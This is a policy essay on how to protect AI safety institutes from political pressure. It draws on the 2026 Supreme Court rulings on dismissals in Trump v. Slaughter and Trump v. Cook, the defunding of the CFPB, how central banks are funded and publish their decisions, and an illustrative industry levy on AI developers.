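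On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on two presidential dismissals. Together, the decisions largely determine which American officials Congress can protect from dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and gave none of the reasons listed in the statute.

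The court decided for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must rely on subordinates to carry out the laws and does not control them if he cannot dismiss them. In *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case, the court had made an exception for the FTC on the theory that it exercised no executive power. Roberts called that theory a fiction, and the court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

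The test in the new ruling is whether an agency carries out a law against private parties. The FTC plainly does, because it writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings, and sues companies for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. In 2020 the court struck down protection from dismissal for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the new ruling extends that decision to committees.

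In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Limiting the number of commissioners from one party achieves little if the president can dismiss all the members of the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. Staggered seven-year terms also do little to slow a president's appointments if the president can create vacancies at any time by dismissing commissioners without cause.

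The ruling also poses a risk for anyone drafting an AI bill, because when the court strikes down a protection from dismissal, it usually leaves the agency's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. If Congress gives an AI regulator strong powers because it expects the regulator to be independent, a president could likewise end up controlling those powers. Congress could guard against this with a clause that ends the powers if a court removes the protection.

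### Who should answer to voters

A disagreement about accountability underlies the legal argument. Roberts argued that voters who dislike what an agency does should know whom to blame "and whom to fire", and that they can't hold the president responsible for agency leaders the president can't dismiss. He added that agencies free of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty and ties to the timber industry than to expertise.

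Sotomayor replied that impartiality and stability matter as well as accountability to the president. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and reviewing its budget, and its priorities shifted with each administration. She also cited early American writers who feared that officials without job security would become servile.

Roberts's argument is the more convincing one for an AI regulator that can block a product, since that decision belongs to elected politicians. It is weak for an institute that tests AI systems, because a president who can dismiss the person reporting test results can also keep those results from voters. The majority did not discuss this problem, since the FTC was not mainly a source of information about the government's own performance.

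### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook's case began in August 2025, when William Pulte, who heads the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. She denies it. Trump posted that she must resign less than half an hour after the letter was published, and five days later he announced that he was dismissing her. No president had ever tried to dismiss a Fed governor. A trial court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

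The court refused by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. The court rejected the government's argument that courts may not review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor. It also rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government wanted the word to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, which would have excluded anything she did before joining the Fed.

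Roberts took a position between the two, describing "a substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. The main question is whether the reason for removal shows that the governor is unfit for office, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. Roberts wrote that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know it, and it would weigh on them when they voted. An evaluator deciding how to word an unwelcome finding would have the same worry.

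The decision rested on procedure. Under a rule the court had stated in 1901, an official who has a fixed term and protection from dismissal must receive notice of the charges and a chance to reply. Roberts said this requires some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline. A written exchange would be enough, but a social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet the requirement.

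Exempting the Fed from the rule in *Slaughter* was harder to justify, and Roberts relied on history to do it. Congress founded the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816. They influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control, and Roberts placed the Fed in the same tradition. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that those banks had no governmental power over anyone, while the Fed writes rules, imposes fines and bans people from banking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She also thought the court should not have addressed the issue, because the government had not challenged the Fed's protection.

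Their objections have merit, and show that the exception is narrow. It depends on monetary policy and the precedent of two early banks, so an AI body could not claim it just because it has expertise or needs a reputation for independence. The court added in its sixth footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

### The second attempt to remove Lisa Cook

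According to another footnote, the president could try again to dismiss Cook if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. On 9 October 2026 Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on 5 November, PBS News reported in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The court's opinion had used the same name for a committee that President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials.

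Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee biased and said Cook would be at official meetings in Europe on that date. In mid-October, Rugaber (2026) reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that Lowell had not ruled out a later appearance. Prosecutors had not charged Cook with any crime at that point. On 6 November the Justice Department and Cook jointly asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

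The White House moved the hearing to 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). On 17 November, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Lowell released a letter refusing to take part and describing the committee as a façade for a decision already made. The same article names the three members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the agency that deals with job discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. The committee will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook, and officials had warned her that it might hold her absence against her.

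In early December Cook was still a governor, more than fifteen months after Trump first announced her dismissal. For-cause protection has kept her in her job and free to vote, but she has still had to face the accusation, the lawsuit and the hearing, and a less determined official might have resigned. The procedure alone offers limited help, because a president can follow it and then dismiss the official anyway. If Trump dismisses her again, her defence will depend mainly on whether a judge thinks a disputed mortgage form passes the "substantial threshold", a question the court has not answered.

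### What is left for a US AI body

An AI regulator that writes binding rules, fines developers or blocks models would exercise executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could remove its leaders at will. This would apply to the regulator proposed in the three bills before Congress, whatever protection the bills gave its head.

Congress has more freedom to make a body independent if it only tests and reports. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature" that may merely assist Congress in making laws. Testing an AI model and telling legislators what it can do fits this description well.

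There are reasons for caution. *Buckley* was about who may appoint officials, and the court mentioned it mainly to identify a question it was leaving for later. Thomas did not join the part of the opinion with the quotation, so that part had five votes instead of six. A few pages earlier, the same opinion treats investigative powers as typically executive. The two passages are consistent if an investigation's purpose determines whether it is executive. Checking whether a company has broken the law would then be executive and informing Congress would not, but the court did not draw this distinction.

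A 1986 case, *Bowsher v. Synar*, suggests another limit. Congress had told the comptroller general, who runs its audit office, to calculate budget cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court held that this was executive power, although the comptroller only wrote a report. A law that automatically blocked a model because of an independent evaluator's verdict would probably fail for the same reason. The evaluator could publish the verdict, but somebody answerable to the president would have to act on it.

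The power to compel access to models falls between these cases. Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, so a body that assists Congress might be able to demand access to a model. But under both *Buckley* and *Slaughter*, deciding to sue a developer that refused would be an executive function. So the body would have to ask Congress or the Justice Department to enforce its demand, and the department answers to the president.

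| Type of US AI body | Can Congress protect its leaders from dismissal by the president? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator that makes rules, imposes fines or blocks models | No | Settled by *Slaughter* |
| Body that tests models with developers' consent and reports to Congress | Probably | Inference, as no court has considered such a body |
| The same body with power to demand models | Perhaps, if others enforce the demand | Weaker inference |
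| Body whose verdict automatically blocks a model | Almost certainly not | Strong inference from *Bowsher* |
| Chief evaluator working under a head whom the president can dismiss | Possibly | Open, though older cases allow it for some junior officials |
| AI regulator inside the Fed | Doubtful | Open, since footnote 6 of *Cook* withholds approval |

Congress could protect the person in charge of testing at CAISSI from dismissal without creating a new agency. A Supreme Court decision from 1886 lets Congress protect officials whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* did not overrule it. But Sotomayor noted that the majority did not address this point, and she doubted that its reasoning could be limited to the most senior officials, so Congress should expect a legal challenge.

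An AI body modelled on the comptroller general's office would sit outside the executive branch, making it safer from the president but more exposed to legislators. Congress can remove the comptroller general by joint resolution for any of five listed reasons, after notice and a hearing. Legislators also hear from AI companies, receive campaign contributions and may have a data centre in their district.

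Congress can also make dismissals more visible without forbidding them. The law already requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and misconduct within a department. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving that notice. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Requiring a president to explain a dismissal is better than nothing, but it only helps if Congress cares about the explanation. Requiring the Senate to confirm CAISSI's director might do more, because the ruling does not affect the Senate's role in appointments.

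### British and European law

British law has no rule like the one in *Slaughter*. Parliament can protect any official from dismissal by ministers, and a later Parliament can remove that protection. The governor of the Bank of England serves one eight-year term, and the Bank may dismiss the governor only with the Treasury's consent and on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy or unfitness. The head of the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, has stronger protection. That official serves a single ten-year term and can be removed early only if both houses of Parliament ask the monarch to do so.

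For an AI body, the Office for Budget Responsibility is probably the better model. It publishes economic forecasts that can embarrass the Treasury, but it doesn't set policy. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair, and can dismiss the chair only on limited grounds. A similar rule for AISI would need an Act of Parliament. AISI's leaders are currently civil servants in a government department. Employment law gives them some protection against losing their jobs, but none against being moved to another post.

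Britain's statutory protections against dismissal work only if somebody insists on them. In January 2025, ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth and pressed Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the competition authority, to step down well before his five-year term ended. He agreed, so ministers did not have to show a legal ground for dismissing him. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business.

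EU law gives central bankers unusually strong protection. A member state may dismiss its central bank governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal directly to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. The court annulled the ban the next year because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. A rule that stops a government from removing an official on invented charges can also delay the removal of a guilty one.

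In 2014 the same court protected an official outside central banking, ruling that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. It reasoned, much as Roberts later did, that a supervisor who fears losing the job may start doing what the government wants before being asked. EU data protection law gave the supervisor that protection, but the head of the European AI Office has no similar protection. The Office is part of the Commission, which can move its officials between posts.

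EU legislators could create a separate agency and give its director a fixed term and a right to challenge dismissal. EU case law limits how much discretion such an agency may have over companies, but testing models and publishing findings should be well within that limit. The obstacle in Britain and the EU is therefore political. In the United States, even a Congress that wanted to protect the director from dismissal would have to keep the agency's powers narrow.

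## Securing the budget

Even a director whom nobody can dismiss needs money for staff and computers, and a legislature that sets the budget every year can cut it without giving a reason. Central banks avoid this problem by earning their own income. An AI safety institute earns nothing, so its designers have to find another way to protect its budget. The troubles of one American financial regulator since 2025 show what can go wrong.

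### How central banks pay for themselves

A central bank earns its own income, so a finance minister cannot put pressure on it by withholding a grant. It creates money and uses it to buy assets, mainly government bonds, which pay interest. It pays no interest on banknotes, and it usually pays commercial banks less on their deposits than it earns on its bonds. A central bank that has issued 100 billion in banknotes and holds the same amount in bonds paying 3 percent earns 3 billion a year. If its staff, buildings and printing cost 1 billion, it can hand the other 2 billion to the government.

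The Fed comes closest to this simple picture. Its board sets its own budget and charges the cost to the twelve regional reserve banks, which hold the bonds. The reserve banks pay their expenses and a dividend to member banks, then send the rest of their income to the Treasury. For 2021 they sent more than $100 billion. Congress can still change the rules. In 2015 it limited the surplus the Fed may keep and spent the excess, about $19 billion, on highways.

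The EU treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's (ECB) financial independence. The ECB earns interest on bonds, foreign reserves and an 8 percent share of euro banknotes, and its profits go to the euro countries' national central banks. It funds bank supervision separately, by charging the supervised banks more than €600 million a year. These banks split roughly a tenth of the bill equally and the rest by size and riskiness.

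The Bank of England passes the profit on its banknotes to the Treasury. It used to fund its policy work by requiring commercial banks to keep interest-free deposits with it, which it then invested. Those investments brought in too little when interest rates were low, so a levy replaced the scheme in March 2024. Banks above a certain size now pay in proportion to their deposits and similar debts. An AI body can't create money, but it could be funded by a similar levy.

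### Central banks that lose money

Even a central bank's income can disappear. The Fed bought trillions of dollars of bonds that paid low interest, largely by crediting commercial banks' accounts at the Fed. When it raised rates in 2022, it had to pay more interest on those accounts than it earned on the bonds. At a rate of 5 percent, it lost $30 billion a year on each trillion dollars of bonds that yielded 2 percent. It lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. It kept paying its staff and recorded the losses as an amount to recover from future profits before it resumes payments to the Treasury.

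The 1992 index leaves out control of the budget, so studies based on it provide little evidence about financial independence. Research on losses is more direct, but its results conflict. Ulrich Klüh and Peter Stella found in 2008 that financially weak central banks tended to have higher inflation, especially when the weakness was severe. Soňa Benecká and co-authors at the Czech National Bank later found that the link was weak and often disappeared when they changed the method. The Czech National Bank and Chile's central bank had both kept inflation low for years while their debts exceeded their assets.

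Central bankers seem to worry about reporting a loss. Igor Goncharov, Vasso Ioannidou and Martin Schmalz compared the accounts of more than 150 central banks and found far more small profits than small losses, although chance should produce similar numbers of each. The gap was wider where political pressure was stronger, and banks that reported small profits also tended to have looser policy and higher inflation. These correlations don't prove that the wish to avoid a loss caused the looser policy.

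A loss can also force an independent central bank to ask politicians for help. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, asked parliament for about 44 billion kronor in 2024 after heavy losses on its bonds, and received 25 billion. In Britain, the Treasury promised in advance to cover losses on the bonds the Bank of England bought after 2009. The Treasury collected about £124 billion while the bonds were profitable and has since had to pay money back. Such a promise is safer for the central bank because it doesn't have to negotiate while it is short of money.

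### Money without tenure

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to enforce the laws on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. To protect the bureau from lobbying over its budget, Congress had the Federal Reserve pay for it. Each quarter the Fed transfers the amount that the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary", up to a legal cap. Opponents argued that this broke the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under an appropriation. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for spending it, so Congress does not have to vote on the money every year.

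By then presidents had been free to dismiss the director at will for four years, so the bureau's funding was secure but its leadership was not. On 7 February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought its acting director. Vought kept his job running the White House budget office throughout, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Paoletta becomes CFPB acting director* (2026). On 8 February he told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the coming quarter. CFPB's *Funds transfer requests* shows no further letter to the Fed until January 2026. An acting director in Trump's first term had also requested no money, but only for one quarter.

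The bureau had enough savings to operate for a while, but much of its work stopped anyway. The Fed's inspector general, who also oversees the bureau, reviewed the effects in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). After three orders to stop work in eight days, staff paused 463 examinations and routine reviews of financial companies, along with 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period, the bureau paid the equivalent of about 1,447 people not to work. For more than two weeks, nobody forwarded consumers' complaints to the companies, because the bureau had sent its database contractor a termination notice and the employees who would have noticed the problem were under orders not to work.

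In April 2025 the bureau told more than 1,400 of its roughly 1,600 employees that they would lose their jobs, and a judge stopped the dismissals the next day. Staff later resumed some work. By January 2026 the bureau had dropped 18 lawsuits and had opened only two new investigations since the previous February. It planned 64 examinations for 2026, after completing 200 in 2024.

Congress then cut the maximum transfer in the budget law of July 2025. Congressional Research Service (2026) reported a 46 percent reduction for that fiscal year, from $823 million to $446 million. In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), the bureau's deputy director proposed keeping 556 of the 1,174 remaining employees if the courts allowed it, and argued that the bureau could not comply with the new cap without cutting staff. Pay for the 1,723 posts in the old budget would have exceeded the new cap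 of $466.8 million. But at the same average cost, paying the 1,174 remaining employees would cost only about $359 million. Departures had already provided much of the necessary savings, so the cap alone does not explain the proposed cuts.

The Fed's losses supplied another argument for cutting off the bureau. The statute lets the Fed pay the bureau from its "combined earnings", which Justice Department lawyers interpreted in November 2025 as profits instead of revenue. On that reading, a loss-making Fed could not legally pay the bureau anything (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB does an about face on its funding from Fed*). Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this on 30 December. She noted that the payments had continued through the years of losses (Banking Dive) and called the new reading a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Two more judges ruled against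 the administration in 2026, the second in September (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

Vought obeyed the court's order but asked for less each time. The Fed transferred $248.9 million for the last quarter of 2024, before he arrived, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). He requested $145 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $75.8 million for the second. In July he requested $51.7 million for the third quarter. He wrote in *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (Vought, 2026) that he had chosen this amount only to comply with the order and that the bureau could do its duties with much less.

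Congress had let the director decide how much money the bureau needed so that legislators could not interfere, but a director who wanted a smaller bureau used that power to deprive it of funds. The Fed has similar control over its budget, but a president cannot simply replace the people who set it. An AI institute with its own income would face the same risk as the bureau if ministers could dismiss its head. The institute should receive its money automatically, in an amount that does not depend on a request from the head.

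Automatic payments alone would not have protected the bureau, since an acting director who stops the work can leave the money unspent. The courts protected it partly because the law gives it specific duties, such as running a telephone line and a database for consumer complaints. But the law sets no minimum number of examinations. The restructuring plan would keep 90 of the 127 people who handle complaints and consumer education, but only 77 of the 350 who supervise companies. Work done under a vague duty to "evaluate frontier models" would be just as easy to cut back. An institute could resist such cuts more easily if the law required it to test every model of a stated kind within a stated time.

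Vought drew a different lesson, telling senators in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026) that he had tried to "downscale this agency to the maximum extent possible" and that annual appropriations would make it accountable and should fund it. House Republicans proposed that change in September (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*). Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee had already backed a bill to restore the old funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

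Annual votes are a reasonable check on a regulator that can fine companies, but they matter less for a body that only publishes measurements. They also probably would not have saved the bureau's work. In 2025 the same administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which distributed foreign aid, even though Congress had appropriated its funding.

### What AI institutes receive

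None of the three main AI bodies has its own income, and the government or Commission that runs each one can influence its funding.

| Body | Yearly budget | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Congress votes money for NIST, and officials divide it within limits that Congress suggests |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | The Treasury sets its department's budget for several years, Parliament approves it annually, and ministers divide it |
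| European AI Office | €46.5 million at its start in 2024, for all its work | The Commission allocates staff and money within budgets that EU governments and the European Parliament approve |

The American figure comes from ABC News, and the British one roughly matches the £66 million a year that AISI says it receives. The European figure isn't directly comparable, because the Office also enforces the AI Act and promotes European AI. In 2025 the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million to help test the dangers of general-purpose models, which suggests that only a modest part of the total goes to testing.

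CAISI's money is the least secure. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million to the centre, so the centre has no guaranteed minimum. Agencies usually follow such statements but are not legally required to.

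The annual process also gives politicians several chances to intervene before any money arrives. Under the timetable in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, the department sends one to the White House budget office, and the president sends a budget to Congress. The executive branch also reviews NIST's spending plan. For 2026, the administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million. A House panel instead voted for an increase, MeriTalk reported, so an annual vote can also protect an agency from a president. The administration proposed another cut for 2027 (Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*, 2026).

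Nobody has shown that officials used CAISI's budget to punish it. It received $10 million a year for three successive years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told a House committee it could use more, because experts can earn far more in private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has a bill that would give it $20 million a year, although he thinks it needs close to $100 million. He proposed the larger sum in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

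That uncertainty is a fair objection to fixing any AI institute's budget for long. Too small a budget can be as damaging as an insecure one, because an institute that can't afford to repeat a developer's tests has to rely on the developer's own results.

### Multi-year money and endowments

A legislature can appropriate money for several years at once, which lets an institute hire people and reserve computers without waiting for the next vote. In June 2026 a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed authorising $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). In the US, however, authorising money only permits a later appropriation, so Congress could authorise the full $100 million and then provide $10 million.

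Congress can take back money it has already appropriated. In 2022 it gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion to spend over ten years, and by 2025 it had taken back roughly half. A multi-year appropriation therefore protects an institute from a single bad budget round but not from a determined majority. It works best on a rolling basis, with the legislature adding a third year of funding while two remain.

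A legislature can endow the institute with one large sum to invest, so that it can fund its work from the returns. If the institute spends 4 percent of the endowment each year, it needs 25 times its annual budget, which would be $250 million to replace CAISSI's present funding or $2 billion to match AISI's. A government that disliked a report could then reduce the next year's income only by passing a law to seize the fund. Britain's innovation foundation, Nesta, began as a public body with an endowment from the National Lottery and became a charity outside government in 2012.

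Few legislatures would give $2 billion to an institution with a short record, and the sum might soon be too small. If the cost of testing doubled, the institute would need another $2 billion or have to do less. A broad share fund would also give the institute a stake in the companies it tests, so it would have to exclude those companies or hold government bonds. If the institute's work became poor, elected politicians could no longer cut its budget, which is one of the simplest ways for them to respond.

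### An $80 million levy on five developers

The Bank of England's levy suggests another way, in which developers pay for the institute under a formula written into law. Suppose that a statute sets the institute's budget at $80 million and divides the bill among frontier developers by their revenue from AI in the previous year. Each one pays

levy = $80 million × (its AI revenue ÷ all developers' AI revenue)

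The table applies this to five invented companies. In the last column, an unfavourable evaluation has cost company A half its sales.

| Developer | AI revenue | Levy | Levy after A loses half its sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $32.0 million | $20 million |
| B | $30 billion | $24.0 million | $30 million |
| C | $16 billion | $12.8 million | $16 million |
| D | $10 billion | $8.0 million | $10 million |
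| E | $4 billion | $3.2 million | $4 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $80.0 million | $80 million |

The institute receives $80 million in both cases, so it neither loses by criticising A nor gains by helping A to grow. If the levy were instead fixed at 0.08 percent of revenue, the institute would collect $80 million at first but only $64 million after A's losses. Its staff would then have a reason to worry about the sales of the companies they test. To avoid this, the law should fix the total and let the rate vary.

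Company A can't demand gentler tests by threatening to withhold its contribution, as a voluntary donor could, because the tax authority collects the levy as a legal debt. And because the formula is set in law, a minister who dislikes a finding can't reduce the next payment without publicly asking the legislature to change it. Money from the industry may still bias evaluators in less direct ways.

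The US Food and Drug Administration's fees leave more room for bargaining. Drug companies have helped pay for its reviews since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over fees and targets for review times. An AI levy without an expiry date would give developers fewer chances to bargain.

Someone still has to set the $80 million figure. If it stayed fixed while costs rose by 4 percent a year, after ten years it would buy only what $54 million buys now. The law could link the total to an official index of wages, as the CFPB's cap does, and require a public review every five years. The first review would be important because computing costs might rise much faster than wages. The old total should continue until the legislature votes for a new one.

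The definitions also leave some discretion. A company that sells AI as part of a search engine or office software could attribute most of the revenue to the rest of the product, so the law would need an accounting rule and an outside auditor. A minister who decides which companies count as frontier developers could favour one of them. A published threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing power used in training, would be harder to manipulate.

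Revenue is also a poor measure of how much testing a developer's models require. The Chinese developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing in the country whose institute tests the model, and would then pay nothing. A small domestic company could produce a dangerous model before it had many customers. Legislators could follow the European Central Bank and divide a tenth of the bill equally among the companies. In the example, each company would pay $1.6 million plus its revenue-based share of the other $72 million. E's bill would rise from $3.2 million to about $4.5 million, while A's would fall from $32 million to $30.4 million.

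## Publishing results and making political overrides public

An AI safety institute can have a secure budget and a director nobody can dismiss, and still be unable to tell the public what it found. Central banks now publish so much, and announce the dates so far ahead, that a government would struggle to hide one of their decisions. A few countries also let ministers overrule the central bank, but only in writing and in public. An AI safety institute could adopt both arrangements even if it had no power over companies.

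### What central banks publish

Central banks used to be secretive. Until 1994 the Fed did not announce its interest rate decisions, and traders had to work them out from its market dealings. Kohn recalled that Paul Volcker, the Fed's chair from 1979 to 1987, worried that events would quickly prove published forecasts wrong and that policymakers would still be committed to them. His successor, Alan Greenspan, gradually concluded that needless uncertainty made policy less effective. Ben Bernanke later expanded the forecasts and introduced regular press conferences.

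The table shows what three central banks published in 2025.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Eight a year, on dates fixed in advance | Eight a year, on dates fixed in advance | Eight a year, on dates fixed in advance |
| Minutes | Three weeks later | With the decision | A summary, about four weeks later |
| Votes by name | Yes | Yes | No |
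| Forecasts | Four times a year | Four times a year | Four times a year |
| Fullest record | Transcripts after five years | Transcripts of the main policy discussion after eight years | Minutes after 30 years |

Britain also requires an explanation when policy misses its target. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury must define price stability in writing at least once a year, and it currently defines it as 2 percent inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below that target, the Bank's governor writes an open letter to the chancellor explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The chancellor replies publicly. The governor wrote the first such letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent.

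A fixed calendar makes suppression visible because everyone knows when to expect an announcement. US employment figures follow such a calendar. When President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 1 August 2025, the bureau had published a weak jobs report hours earlier. When a government shutdown that autumn kept the bureau from collecting October's unemployment data, newspapers reported the gap.

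A publication timetable makes a missing report stronger evidence of political suppression. Suppose an institute completes 100 evaluations and officials suppress ten of them. Without a timetable, the institute might also leave 36 of the other 90 unpublished for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff. Officials would then have suppressed only 10 of the 46 missing reports, or 22 percent. If the institute had a timetable and missed only two dates for innocent reasons, officials would have suppressed 10 of the 12 missing reports, or 83 percent.

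### Evidence that openness helps

*Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency Around the World* (Dincer, Eichengreen and Geraats, 2022) scored 112 central banks for every year from 1998 to 2019. Its index has 15 items, each worth 0, ½ or 1, covering a bank's aims, its economic data and forecasts, how it reaches decisions, how promptly it announces and explains them, and whether it reviews its own results. The share of banks publishing numerical forecasts rose from under 10 percent in 1998 to over 60 percent in 2019. Only six banks became less transparent between 2015 and 2019, mostly because they published later or less often.

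The benefits are harder to establish. Countries with calm economies may find it easier to run an open central bank, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Dincer and Eichengreen (2009) used countries' political institutions to predict how open their central banks would be, then compared those predictions with inflation. Inflation varied less where predicted openness was higher, but it was no less persistent. This method works only if political institutions affect inflation solely through openness, which is doubtful because strong institutions also protect a central bank's independence. *Central Bank Transparency and Independence* (Dincer and Eichengreen, 2014) found that openness and independence both affected how much inflation varied, but that the two were hard to separate.

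### How the Fed's meetings changed

The Fed had taped its interest rate meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and committee members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan disclosed that the archives held transcripts of the meetings. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release all future ones after five years. Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing transcripts would stop members from testing half-formed ideas and turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

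Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what 19 committee members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. The meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches. In the part where members debated interest rates, each spoke about 30 percent more words and cited about 45 percent more numbers, but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions.

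These averages could mislead because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and the economy was also changing. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. After the change, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. In the debate on interest rates, they interrupted less and used less dissenting language. Yet their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up the newcomers' topics more often than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity, though they did not test whether the committee set interest rates any better.

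The record of formal dissent is less encouraging. The Fed's governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993 (Calomiris 2020). Calomiris thought members were settling embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Greenspan's authority and a long period of low inflation may also have contributed to the decline. Governors have dissented again since 2024.

An AI institute should therefore publish its results and methods promptly but keep drafts and internal arguments private, perhaps for five years. Researchers need to be able to tell a colleague that a test is badly designed without seeing the remark in a newspaper. A researcher who still disagrees with the final report could add a signed note to it.

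### Overruling a central bank in public

Ministers in Canada, Australia and Britain can direct their central banks under the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, and *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act.

| | Canada | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government act? | When the minister and the bank still disagree after consultation | When the treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree | In "extreme economic circumstances" |
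| What must it disclose? | The directive, immediately in the official gazette and within 15 days in Parliament | The order and a statement from each side, within 15 sitting days | The order, in Parliament, with no stated deadline |
| How long does the order last? | For a period stated in the directive | Until the government ends it | 28 days unless both houses approve it, and three months at most |
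| Known uses | None | None | None |

If the Canadian Parliament is not sitting, the 15-day period starts when it returns. Britain's 28-day period excludes long parliamentary breaks, so an order that ministers issue in July could last well into the autumn without a vote. The Australian law has the best rule on responsibility, because the government must tell the board that it accepts responsibility for the policy.

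Governments may have left their powers to override central banks unused because the publicity would damage them politically, or central banks may have given way quietly before a minister needed to use them. We can't tell which from the lack of orders alone. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024) reported that an independent review of Australia's central bank recommended repealing the government's power to override monetary policy because its existence put the bank's independence at risk. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued that Parliament could still intervene if it disagreed with the bank (The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto*).

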